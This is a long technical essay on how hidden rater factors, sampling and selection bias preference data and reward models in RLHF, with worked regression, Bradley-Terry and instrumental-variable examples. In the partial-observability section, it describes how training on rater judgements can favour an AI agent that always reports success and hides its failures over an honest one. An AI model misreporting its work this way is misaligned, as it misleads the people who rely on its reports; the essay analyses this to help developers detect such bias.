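At ρ = 1, all three designs fall just below 55% accuracy on mismatched pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and the elaborate designs do worst. The training data contain no examples of a rater concerned with harmlessness judging an ordinary request, and a better architecture cannot make up for that. But accuracy on matched pairs rises with ρ, so a developer who tested only on data from the same source would think the reward model was improving.

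A little overlap helps a lot. At ρ = 0.9, about 3,000 of the 30,000 training examples are mismatched, and that is enough for the adversarial model to recover about half of the accuracy it loses between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 1. A developer who cannot randomise all prompts could therefore gain a good deal by randomising a fifth of them, since about half of the randomised prompts would still match the rater's objective. (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a similar loss in a separate experiment on the UltraFeedback dataset, where two features of the responses were correlated and raters played no part.)

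All three models in the simulation received the rater's objective as an input, in both training and testing, so the confounder was known and the only problem was a lack of overlap. Practice is harder because a real chat service has no record of what the user was trying to do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users for reasons, or inferring their objectives from demographics and past conversations, but they tested neither approach and leave unobserved confounding unsolved.

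### How the responses are sampled

Sampling creates no correlation between the responses and unseen rater factors as long as the system generating the responses uses no information about the rater that the reward model lacks. A language model whose only input is the conversation meets this condition. A service that stores memories of its users does not, unless the developer also gives those memories to the reward model. *Remembered as Brief* found that a stored preference for short answers can shorten responses drastically, and the users who receive those short answers are the ones who like them. Switching memory off when generating responses for comparison removes this source of correlation.

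Long conversations can create this correlation even without a memory feature. Zhang and colleagues note that in PRISM, the first-turn responses came from models drawn at random from a set of 21, but in later turns both candidates came from the model the rater had preferred at the start. Somebody who likes chatty answers picks a chatty model and then compares two chatty answers. The two answers therefore probably differ least in chattiness for the raters who care most about it. The reward model can use the earlier conversation as input, but that reveals only part of the rater's taste.

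Meta avoids this when it compares two versions of its character chatbots (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). Annotators chat with both versions at once and choose between their answers at each turn. Meta then continues the conversation from one of the two answers, picked at random. The annotator's taste still affects what they type next, but not which model's answers make up the conversation history.

Random sampling makes responses independent of unseen rater factors, but the responses may still lack variety. Zhang and colleagues sampled answers from 21 leading models and classified them by the values they expressed, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. In 60–80% of cases, four answers from the same model included none expressing traditional values, or none expressing what the researchers call survival values, an emphasis on economic and physical security. People in all five countries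 differed widely on both dimensions. Raters who never see a traditional answer cannot show that they would have liked one, even under random assignment. This is a failure of positivity, which requires a different remedy from confounding.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four answers that "represent diverse values". Averaged across models, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They then had GPT-4o choose between answers according to a given value and trained models on its choices. Models trained on ordinary samples did little better than chance at moving towards that value, while those trained on the varied sets beat the original model in roughly 70–90% of comparisons.

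### Who judges which responses

A developer may deliberately assign annotators to prompts non-randomly, because some questions need an expert. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators. The prompts came from other people's conversations with chatbots, so the annotators did not choose what to ask. But people with relevant degrees judged the science questions, people with software experience judged the code, and fluent speakers judged the other languages. The vendor Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science and code prompts, and the vendor Translated supplied those for languages other than English.

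Annotators at both vendors could call one answer slightly better, better or much better. Scale AI's annotators tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's labels clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may train people to use the scale differently, or that the prompts in other languages may be easier, so that all models answer them about equally well. They took both those prompts and the code prompts from an older collection of chats, but the code prompts still drew strong preferences, so the source alone cannot explain the gap. Because each vendor handled different prompts, the data don't show how much of the gap comes from the vendors' habits and how much from the difficulty of the prompts.

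Sending a few hundred prompts in other languages to both vendors, at random, would have separated them. More generally, a developer can keep the experts and randomize assignments within each pool, for example by choosing at random which qualified chemist judges each chemistry answer. Unobserved differences between chemists are then independent of the responses. The reward model will learn what chemists think of chemistry answers, which is the right target if raters are there to supply evidence about chemistry. It will still mix chemists' tastes with what chemistry requires, and a developer can measure how much only if there is some overlap between pools.

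### The conditions of rating

Instructions, fatigue and screen layout affect raters' choices, but they cause endogeneity only if they vary with the responses. If one team judges a new model's output during a night shift while another judges the old model's output by day, fatigue is correlated with whatever distinguishes the two models. Shuffling pairs across teams, sessions and dates prevents this.

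Raters' unseen purposes affect their judgments more when instructions are vague. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that annotation protocols tend to underspecify the criteria for judging, especially when the raters are experts, because developers expect the reward model to learn the criteria from the choices. If a historian who cares about sources judges history responses, and a programmer who cares whether the code runs judges programming responses, purpose becomes correlated with the style of the response. A common rubric narrows these differences and also discourages the superficial citation checks that even experts make.

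Some choices may not express a stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from three other sources of a label: a rater with no opinion who answers because the task requires it, a preference formed on the spot from whatever stands out, and measurement failure. When a rater has no opinion, the answer is mostly noise. If the developer wants considered judgement, a preference formed from a striking layout is rater error caused by the response itself. Showing a rater the same pair again in reverse order helps to identify both problems.

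#### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Raters may also judge a response by what they expect the AI to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one, so two raters who want the same thing can disagree because they have different beliefs about how well the car drives.

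To test whether beliefs change choices, Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned 259 people recruited online to three groups. One group watched a simulated car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same route, but one was faster and left less room for mistakes. The researchers kept the 146 participants who passed the attention checks, then removed eight at random so that each group had 46. They averaged each person's answers, counting only those given with extreme confidence.

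The groups differed (p = 0.033). People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to have the more cautious average than the less cautious one. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either.

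This is reasonable evidence that beliefs affect choices, but the analysis has a weakness. After people had watched the videos, the researchers discarded 44% of participants and then the less confident answers. If the crash video also changed how confident people felt, the remaining answers no longer come from comparable groups. Endogeneity also requires that beliefs be correlated with responses in real preference data. The experiment cannot show this because the researchers assigned both beliefs and clips at random.

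Raters' beliefs about a model could easily become correlated with its responses. Raters who have spent a week with a weak model expect little of it, and they formed that expectation from the same responses they are now judging. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the AI's limitations and, in long projects, showing them its current behaviour from time to time. In their simulations on a grid with cliffs, accurate beliefs generally led to better policies. When the agent made no mistakes, labels based on the correct belief gave an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.49 for labels based on the belief that 10% of its moves were random. But if raters see the latest model before each round, their beliefs change at the same time as the responses, so a developer who pools the rounds should record what raters saw and compare pairs within a round.

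#### The rater's state

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained distress changes what raters reward. Many annotators work for vendors that also moderate violent or abusive material, and strain from that work could carry over into preference ranking. Ranking can itself be distressing when the prompts concern self-harm or abuse. The paper suggests that strained raters would favour answers that validate feelings immediately and delay practical advice.

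This is a hypothesis, because the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and nobody has shown that strain affected preference labels. The paper's numbers are also illustrative. If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points, the average probability across all labels rises by 3 points. Starting from an even split, this adds 0.12 to the difference in reward, and collecting more labels would not remove it. Shared working conditions would also make the labels less informative. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

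Shuffling the queue would solve only part of this problem. It would make a rater's state independent of the pair on the screen, so strain would no longer be concentrated on distressing prompts. But the average would still include labels from strained raters. Whether that is an error depends on what the average is meant to estimate, and correcting it would require better working conditions or different raters.

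Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. One is that raters' preference for unconditional validation should grow with their exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires records of what each rater saw and when, which companies do not publish. The other four predictions concern the resulting models. To test these, the paper proposes an audit with 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and cases on the border of safety rules, and at least five responses per prompt from each model. The researchers also plan a pilot comparing three training stages of the open model Tulu 3 8B. They would use it to check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable and whether they differ between kinds of prompt. They note that the pilot could not establish that raters' distress caused any difference, because the stages also differ in their data and training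 methods.

### Whose feedback reaches the dataset

Random assignment keeps unseen rater factors independent of the responses people see, but a reward model learns only from the responses they label. Suppose a service shows a detailed or a terse answer at random, and half of its users are engaged. Engaged users react to 20% of answers of either kind. Casual users react to 4% of terse answers but only 1% of detailed ones, which they seldom read to the end. Engaged users then supply 20/24, or 83%, of the reactions to terse answers and 20/21, or 95%, of those to detailed ones, so engagement is correlated with detail in the labeled data.

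*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about feedback that services collect passively. Some responses are more likely than others to prompt a reaction, and silence does not mean dislike, since a satisfied user may not bother to copy the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will give a response a "Love" reaction. The model was biased against safe behaviour, and filtering the data with a safety classifier helped only marginally, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward. Such a bias could arise if people who try to extract harmful answers react with delight when they succeed, while other users hardly react.

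Meta tried several such signals for its chatbots, including thumbs up, thumbs down and love reactions. It kept two for selecting training data, one of which was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. This signal is available for every user, including those who give no explicit feedback, but some people continue in order to complain. Where a developer needs explicit judgements, the safest design is to ask a random sample of users and persuade nearly all of them to answer. Weighting reactions by how likely users were to give them is cheaper but needs more assumptions.

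Cleaning the data after collection can create the same correlation. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. In a simplified version, each pair has three raters drawn at random from a pool that is 80% expert, and experts and laypeople always disagree about jargon. A jargon-heavy pair then survives only if all three raters are experts or all three are laypeople. The probabilities are 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.2³ = 0.008, so experts supply over 98% of the surviving labels on jargon-heavy pairs and 80% of the labels elsewhere.

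Filtering on the responses alone, as Meta does when it limits differences in length and emoji count, cannot link raters to responses in this way. It is also unclear whether dropping disagreements helps. Meta trained one reward model on pairs where three annotators were unanimous and another on one randomly chosen label per pair. On a test set of unanimous pairs, the models scored 70.9% and 71.0%, respectively. The labels concerned how engaging a response was, and Meta cautions that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

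### What later rounds collect

Most developers repeatedly train a policy, release it and collect new comparisons. Time then becomes a common cause of the responses, users, raters and instructions, because all of them change from round to round.

Version 12 of Meta's chatbots used far too many emojis, so the company adjusted its annotation guidelines and data mix for versions 13 to 15, and emoji use fell. Pairs full of emojis therefore came mostly from before the guidelines changed, and pairs with few emojis mostly from after. A reward model trained on all these pairs without their dates cannot separate the effect of the new guidelines from raters' reactions to the responses. Meta reports that it otherwise kept its guidelines as constant as it could to keep labels consistent.

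The audience also changes, because people who disliked an early version tend to leave, so the next round's prompts and reactions come disproportionately from people who liked it. Meta's reward models generalise poorly from one round to the next, as one would expect if several things changed together. A model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of choices in its own latest batch, where annotators judged finished conversations, but only 56–58% in the next three batches. Where annotators chatted with the characters themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50.0% and 51.3%, which is close to guessing. These figures do not prove confounding, because new kinds of response would lower accuracy even if the raters were identical.

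To tell these explanations apart, a developer has to hold some factors fixed. Adding some of the old model's responses to the new round shows whether raters now judge them differently, and having current raters relabel a sample of old pairs tests the effect of the guidelines. Assigning users to model versions at random, as Meta does in week-long trials, makes the users independent of the version at the start. But if the better version keeps casual users for longer, they will supply more of its data, and user characteristics will again be correlated with the version.

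### When the rater cannot see what happened

At every step so far, the unobserved factor has been something about the rater that is hidden from the reward model. Under partial observability, the rater can't see everything the model did. For example, a coding agent may work for an hour and change dozens of files, while the rater sees only a summary and has to judge the work by guessing what happened.

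Write s for everything the agent did, o for what the rater sees, and G(s) for the value of what the agent did. A careful rater who sees o considers each course of events that could have produced it, gives it a probability B(s | o), and judges the average:

G_O(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s).

If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with these judgements, the reward model learns G_O(o) instead of G(s), however many labels it gets. Two trajectories that look the same to the rater receive the same reward, even if one succeeds and the other fails badly.

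Suppose raters think a report of success has an 80% chance of being true. One agent completes 70% of its tasks and admits its failures, so raters credit it with an average success rate of 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. Another completes 60% but always reports success, so raters credit it with 80%. Raters therefore underestimate the honest agent by 14 points and overestimate the dishonest one by 20. Training on these judgements favours the agent that hides its failures, even though it completes fewer tasks.

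This is rater error, not confounding. The agent's behaviour determines what the rater sees, which determines the choice, and no outside factor affects both the behaviour and the choice. Assigning raters at random would not change any number in the example. An instrument that changed how often agents report success would not remove the error either, because it would affect the choice through the same mistaken beliefs.

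Confounding can also arise if some raters see more information than others. For example, if only senior engineers can open the test logs and the vendor sends them the longest coding sessions, access to the logs is an unobserved rater factor correlated with session length. Giving access to a random half of the raters would remove this correlation, and comparing the two halves would show how much the logs change raters' choices.

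## Working out the size and direction of the bias in pairwise data

An unseen rater factor that is correlated with the responses can bias the reward model's estimates. The omitted-variable formula for linear regression gives developers most of what they need to work out the size and direction of this bias, but in pairwise data each quantity in the formula becomes a difference between two responses.

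Suppose that rater i gets from response j the utility

U_ij = b·x_j + γq_ij + e_ij,

where x is length, q is something the analyst does not observe, and e is noise. The difference in utility between responses A and B is then

b·d + γg + noise,

where d = x_A − x_B is the feature gap and g = q_A − q_B is the gap in the unobserved part. If raters reported this difference directly, least squares would give

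estimated slope = b + γ · Cov(d, g) / Var(d).

An unobserved rater factor biases the slope only if it affects the two responses' utilities differently and that difference is correlated with the difference in their features.

### Rater factors that cancel

In the earlier chat service example, engaged users rated every response generously, which raised the apparent effect of length from 1 to 2. If the service had asked each user to compare two responses, the generosity would have raised both utilities by 2u, so g would be zero and the slope would be 1 without any instrument.

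The textbook chapter *Utility-based Choice Theory* divides utility into a part that depends only on the chooser, a part that depends only on the option, and a part that depends on their interaction. Only differences in utility affect a choice, so the part that depends only on the chooser drops out, but the interaction remains. In the chapter's commuting example, people with higher incomes care less about the cost of a journey, so income changes how they weigh a cheap bus against an expensive car.

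Anything that depends only on the prompt cancels in the same way, and Kallus relies on this when he derives his single-index model. But Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that prompts rarely have a purely additive effect. They give the example of conciseness, where the best level is higher for a summary than for a piece of creative writing. The algebra is the same for raters who each have an ideal length m. If utility is −(x − m)², the difference between two responses is

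−(x_A² − x_B²) + 2m·d,

so the rater's ideal length multiplies the gap and does not cancel.

Cancellation also requires the same person to judge both responses. A thumbs-up on a single answer is still fully affected by how generous the user is. A habit of picking the answer on the left does not cancel either, because it favours one response over the other, but shuffling the order makes its effect independent of the feature gap.

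Economists get a similar cancellation with fixed effects, a method that subtracts each person's or firm's average from repeated observations of it. This subtraction can add bias when slopes also differ between individuals, and the same is true of pairwise data. The econometrics post *Why Adding Fixed Effects May Increase Bias* (2025) constructs an example in which a plain regression is unbiased but the fixed-effects regression is biased for this reason.

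### Tastes that are correlated with the gap

Let c be a rater's taste for length, and suppose that the rater chooses response A with probability 0.5 + cd. If the developer shuffles the order of the responses, d averages zero, and a regression of the choice on the gap has the slope

E[c d²] / E[d²] = E[c] + Cov(c, d²) / E[d²].

One factor of d comes from the rater, whose taste for length matters more when the responses differ more in length. The other comes from least squares, which gives more influence to pairs with a wide gap. The estimate is therefore biased if raters with a stronger taste for length tend to see wider or narrower gaps than other raters. Shuffling the responses within each pair does not remove this bias, because it changes the sign of d but not d².

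In an example population, half the raters are specialists, who prefer longer responses and see pairs that differ in length by 2 units. The other half are laypeople, who slightly prefer shorter responses and see pairs that differ by 1 unit.

| | Taste c | Gap d | Chance of choosing the longer answer | Weight in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.15 | ±2 | 80% | 80% |
| Laypeople | −0.05 | ±1 | 45% | 20% |

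The average of cd² is (0.15 × 4 − 0.05 × 1)/2 = 0.275, and the average of d² is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. The fitted slope is 0.275/2.5 = 0.11, more than twice the average taste of 0.05. Each specialist counts four times as much as a layperson because the specialist's gaps are twice as wide and the slope weights each person by the square of the gap.

Swapping the gaps, so that specialists see ±1 and laypeople ±2, gives a slope of −0.01. This would suggest a slight dislike of length, even though the population likes it on average. If both groups saw equally wide gaps, the slope would be 0.05.

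The formula is a case of a general regression result that Juodis and Weidner (2026), in *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects*, trace to the economist Joshua Angrist's 1998 work. When effects differ between people, a pooled slope is a weighted average of the individual slopes, with weights proportional to how much the regressor varies for each person. The weights are never negative, so the slope in the example must lie between −0.05 and 0.15. But *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* (2024) points out that such an average is seldom the quantity of interest. Here it weights raters by the squared difference in length between the answers they happened to see, which is not what developers set out to measure.

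For a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list, the weight is the share of a rater's pairs in which only one response has it. Suppose half of all answers to programmers contain a list, and 5% of answers to poets do. If the service draws the two responses independently, they differ in 50% of the programmers' pairs and 9.5% of the poets' pairs, so a programmer's taste for lists gets more than five times the weight of a poet's.

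#### Predicting the direction

A developer can often guess the sign of Cov(c, d²) without observing anyone's taste. For example, a service might remember which users want short answers. In the experiment described earlier, this kind of memory cut the median answer to about 18% of its length. If the gaps between answers shrank in the same proportion, the squared gaps would fall to about 3% of their former size. Users who dislike length would then have almost no influence on the slope, and the reward model would overestimate how much people like long answers.

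PRISM's later turns may have the opposite bias, since the raters who care most about chattiness probably saw pairs of answers that were about equally chatty. If most of these raters like chatty answers, the data understate the average taste for chattiness.

In these cases, the bias in a linear model depends on the width of the length gaps within pairs, and a difference in the average length of the answers does not cause bias. Wooldridge (2005), in *Fixed-Effects and Related Estimators*, derives conditions under which fixed-effects estimators recover the average slope even though individual slopes are correlated with the regressors. The regression here meets them if taste is uncorrelated with the squared gap. Specialists could see answers of around 1,000 words and laypeople answers of around 200, and the regression would still recover the average slope as long as the gaps within pairs were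 equally wide for both groups.

Average length matters again when the reward model is a language model, because it can fit more than a straight line. It could learn the specialists' preference for longer answers from answers of around 1,000 words, and the laypeople's preference for shorter ones from answers of around 200. Its reward would then fall with length among short answers and rise with length among long ones, although no rater has such preferences. If the prompts reveal who is asking, the model can also learn a separate slope for each group's prompts. Whether this is a mistake depends on the target quantity.

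#### More than one feature

Juodis and Weidner caution that the weighted-average interpretation holds only for a single regressor. With several regressors, the coefficient on one feature can also reflect people's tastes for another, a problem econometricians call contamination bias.

Suppose we add formatting to the example, and no rater cares about it. In the specialists' pairs, the longer answer always has one more list than the shorter one. In the laypeople's pairs, the answer with the extra list is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. Regressing the raters' choices on the gaps in length and number of lists gives a slope of 0.083 for length and 0.067 for formatting. Formatting gets a positive slope because lists go with length only in the specialists' pairs, so the number of lists helps predict the choices of the specialists, who like length most. A policy trained on this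 reward would add lists even though no rater cares about them.

### The same population in a Bradley-Terry model

Reward models use the logistic curve, so the sizes change. At the maximum of the likelihood, the model's predicted choices match the actual ones on average when each pair is weighted by its gap. For the original population of specialists and laypeople, the slope b therefore solves

2σ(2b) + σ(b) = 2 × 0.80 + 0.45 = 2.05,

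which gives b ≈ 0.47 in log odds per unit of length. The specialists' own slope is the log odds of 80%, divided by the gap of 2, or 0.69. The laypeople's is the log odds of 45%, or −0.20. These average about 0.25, so the fitted slope is nearly twice the average, much as in the linear case.

The fitted model predicts that 61% of raters prefer an answer one unit longer and 72% prefer one two units longer. If the whole population judged such pairs, the shares would be 55% and 60%.

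### What the policy does with the error

In most RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the starting model is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for the policy that best trades reward against this penalty:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

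Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by a small β and then taking the exponential can turn a modest error in the reward into a large error in the policy.

If β = 0.1 and two answers differ only in length, by one unit, training with the average slope of 0.246 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(2.46), or about 12. Training with the fitted slope of 0.467 multiplies them by exp(4.67), or about 106, which makes the odds about nine times too high. If the answers differ by two units, the odds are about 82 times too high. A much stronger penalty, with β = 1, would reduce the error to a factor of 1.25 per unit.

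These factors make the new policy's answers longer. If the reference policy's answer lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit, the new policy's average length rises by the slope divided by β. This increase is about 2.5 units with the average slope and 4.7 with the fitted slope.

Developers may tune β until the policy has moved a chosen distance from the reference. Kallus's objective builds this in by maximising reward subject to a fixed limit on the divergence. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number then leaves the resulting policy unchanged. If length were the only feature, the policy would lengthen its answers by the same amount whether the slope was 0.25 or 0.47, because it would reach the limit at the same point.

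When the reward depends on more than one feature, the error changes how far the policy shifts each feature under a fixed limit on divergence. Suppose accuracy and length are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 in the reference policy's answers, and the reward model correctly gives accuracy a slope of 0.5. At the same divergence, the inflated slope on length makes the policy add 54% more length and gain nearly a fifth less accuracy than it would with the correct slope. A fixed limit on divergence therefore protects against errors in the reward's overall scale, but not against errors in the relative weights of features.

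### Unseen variation that is independent of the responses

In a linear regression, an omitted variable that is unrelated to the regressor adds noise and causes no bias. Choice models behave differently, as Yatchew and Griliches (1985) showed in *Specification Error in Probit Models*. Suppose a rater's difference in utility is b·d plus a standard normal noise term, and add an unseen term that is independent of the gap and normally distributed with variance σ². (Here σ is a standard deviation, not the logistic function.) The rater now chooses A with probability

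Φ(b·d / √(1 + σ²)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. A probit model has to assume that the noise has variance 1, so it estimates the slope as b multiplied by 1/√(1 + σ²). If the unseen term varies as much as the original noise, the estimate is 0.71b, and if its variance is three times as large, 0.5b. A larger sample does not remove this shrinkage, which econometricians call attenuation. Factors that raise both utilities equally still cancel, so only those that separate the two responses contribute to σ².

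*Robustness of Logit Analysis* (Cramer, 2006) tested whether the logistic model behaves the same way. Cramer simulated choices that depended on two independent variables and logistic noise, all with the same variance, then fitted the model without one of the variables. Across 100 samples of 3,000 choices, the average coefficient on the remaining variable fell from 1.00 to 0.66, slightly below the 0.7 that the formula predicts. But the variable's average effect on the probability of choosing an option stayed at 0.129. The smaller coefficient correctly describes the share of people who change their choice, so it is biased only as an estimate of the strength of each person's preference.

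The effect of attenuation on the policy depends on whether it shrinks all reward differences by the same factor. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying the reward by c at a fixed β has the same effect as dividing β by c. If all reward differences shrink to 0.71 of their size, a policy trained with a β of 0.1 behaves as if β were 0.14. It stays closer to the reference policy but makes the same trade-offs between features. A developer who tunes β to reach a given divergence from the reference policy will undo this change without noticing it.

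Attenuation is uneven when the unseen variation is in people's tastes. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, derives the choice probabilities for a probit model in which each person draws their own taste for each attribute. With one feature, an average taste of c̄, a standard deviation of τ and noise of variance 1, the probability is

Φ(c̄d / √(1 + τ²d²)).

The gap now appears in the denominator, so estimates from wide gaps shrink more. With c̄ and τ both equal to 0.5, pairs with a gap of 1 give an estimated taste of 0.45 per unit, while pairs with a gap of 4 give only 0.22. As the gap grows, the probability that a rater picks the longer response approaches 84%, which is the share of people who like length at all. Four steps of 0.45 add up to 1.8, but a single gap of 4 gives a total of only 0.89, so no reward function can fit both kinds of pair exactly. The slope a developer gets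 therefore depends on the mix of gaps in the dataset, even when that mix is unrelated to who the raters are.

Raters may also differ in how consistently they choose. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common approach that gives each rater a rationality parameter, a number that multiplies every difference in reward. It notes that a single number fixed across all contexts captures only part of how raters differ.

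Even in this simple model, the way raters are assigned to pairs can distort the learned trade-offs. Suppose everyone values a unit of accuracy and a unit of length equally, but careless raters have half the rationality of careful ones. If careful raters judge the pairs that differ in accuracy and careless raters judge those that differ in length, a reward model without rater information will give accuracy twice the weight of length. The policy will then learn the wrong trade-off, even though all the raters share one ranking of the responses.

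### Correlated features and scarce data

A reward model can also get the weights wrong because two features of the responses usually occur together, a problem that is easy to confuse with endogeneity. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar isolated this problem in an experiment on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with AI-generated scores. They defined the reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, then labelled each pair according to this reward, breaking ties at random. There were no raters, so no unobserved rater factor could affect the labels.

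Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, each with a different correlation between the gap in truthfulness and the gap in instruction-following, from 0 to 0.9. The reward models received only numerical representations of the text from Llama 3 8B and had to learn the relevant features from the labels. The researchers tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on conflicting pairs, where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

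| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs | Conflicting pairs in training (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 14% |

The last column uses Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's formula for normally distributed gaps, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. Conflicting pairs are harder even without correlation, probably because the two features partly offset each other and leave a smaller difference in reward. Correlation further lowers accuracy on these pairs, from 64.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changes, because any positive weights give the right answer when both features favour the same response. The middle of the table is the most realistic, since the correlation across the whole of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

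This is a shortage of data. Even at a correlation of 0.9, about 2,150 of the 15,000 pairs are conflicting, and those pairs contain the information needed to separate the two weights. In a linear regression, a correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 5.3 at 0.9. The 15,000 pairs therefore estimate the weights about as precisely as 2,850 uncorrelated pairs would. The estimates are imprecise, but they still converge on one quarter and three quarters as the dataset grows. Identification would fail only if the correlation were perfect, because many combinations of weights would then fit the data equally well, however many pairs the developer collected.

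The fitted slope for the specialists and laypeople converges on 0.47, so a dataset a hundred times larger would only narrow the confidence interval around that number. With correlated features, collecting more of the same data does work, but slowly. At a correlation of 0.9, a developer would need about 52,000 pairs to get as many conflicting ones as 15,000 pairs with uncorrelated features contain, so it is more efficient to generate conflicting pairs on purpose.

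## Looking for a valid instrument in preference data

Collecting more pairs can separate two correlated features, but it cannot remove a correlation between the responses and raters' unobserved tastes. A developer needs an instrument to deal with that correlation. *Mining Causality* (Han, 2024) states the three conditions for a valid instrument in terms of potential outcomes. Let Y(d, z) be the choice a rater would make if the feature gap were d and the instrument were z. Relevance requires the distribution of the gap to change with z. Exclusion requires Y(d, z) = Y(d), so the instrument affects the choice only through the gap. Independence requires Y(d) to be independent of z.

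Data can rarely settle whether the exclusion restriction holds, so Han describes the usual arguments for it as largely rhetorical. To find candidate instruments, Han had GPT-4 play a decision-maker and list factors that would influence the decision but affect the outcome in no other way. For length in preference data, the equivalent is a factor that could change an answer's length without giving the rater any other reason to choose or reject it.

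### Random instructions to the generating model

The most natural candidate is an instruction such as "be brief", which the developer adds to the prompt for one of the two responses, picked at random, and hides from the rater. Only one response can receive it, because adding it to both would shorten both without making either one more likely to be longer.

Wu and colleagues call this kind of random assignment an intention-to-treat variable, because it influences what people receive without fully determining it. One of their examples is the Oregon health insurance experiment, where a lottery gave people the chance to apply for public insurance, but not all winners enrolled. Here the instruction corresponds to the lottery, and the actual length of the answer corresponds to insurance coverage.

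Relevance is easy to establish, although its strength depends on the model. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a request for a short answer cut the median response of large models by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78, but shortened small models' responses by only 15%.

Independence holds because the instruction is drawn at random, even on a live service where users write their own prompts and the system remembers them. A user's own request for brevity also shortens the answer, but it is not a valid instrument because it reflects the user's taste, which the developer cannot observe. The developer also has to collect a choice from nearly everyone, or the instruction may affect who ends up in the data.

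Even with a perfect random draw, the estimate may not be the average taste. Take the specialists and laypeople from the previous section, whose tastes for length were 0.15 and −0.05, and suppose that the instruction opens a gap of 2 units in specialists' pairs and 1 unit in laypeople's. The instrumental estimate is

(0.15 × 2 − 0.05 × 1) / (2 + 1) ≈ 0.083,

while least squares gave 0.11 and the true average is 0.05. The instrument weights raters by the size of the gap that the instruction opens for them, and least squares weights them by its square. An instruction to cut a fixed number of words would come closer to the average than "be brief", which probably removes more words from long answers.

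The exclusion restriction is the weak point, because telling a model to be brief changes more than the word count. According to the title of *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, the instruction reversed the ranking of models by performance, which could not happen if it had not changed the substance of their answers. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that simple directives such as asking for a minimal answer shortened responses considerably while preserving quality. But it measured quality with Rouge-L, which counts the words that a response shares, in the same order, with a target answer. A response can keep those words and still lose a caveat or an explanation that a rater would have valued.

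Some indirect evidence on exclusion comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a language model judges each answer against a baseline's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that one model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to answer concisely or in as much detail as possible. Adjusting the win rates for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. If the instructions had changed only length and the adjustment were correct, the adjusted win rate would not have varied. Nearly a quarter of the original range remained, so either the adjustment misjudged the effect of length or the instructions also swayed the judge in other ways.

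Randomizing a brevity instruction therefore identifies the joint effect of everything the instruction changes. A developer needs to know this effect when deciding whether to put "be brief" in the policy's prompt.

### Why one instruction moves many features

Tools more precise than a written instruction have the same problem. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) tried to change one property of a text at a time by intervening inside the language model that wrote it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They then steered the model by strengthening a chosen feature while it wrote.

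One of these features corresponded to insults. The researchers gave a model a speech from a city council meeting in favour of banning leaf blowers and asked it to reply as a member of the council. Without steering, the reply supported the ban. With mild steering, it included concerns about businesses and homeowners who rely on leaf blowers, and with stronger steering it included mockery of the speaker. A developer could randomize the steering strength, which would change the number of insults, but the exclusion restriction would still fail because people who read the replies would be reacting to the change of position as well as to the rudeness.

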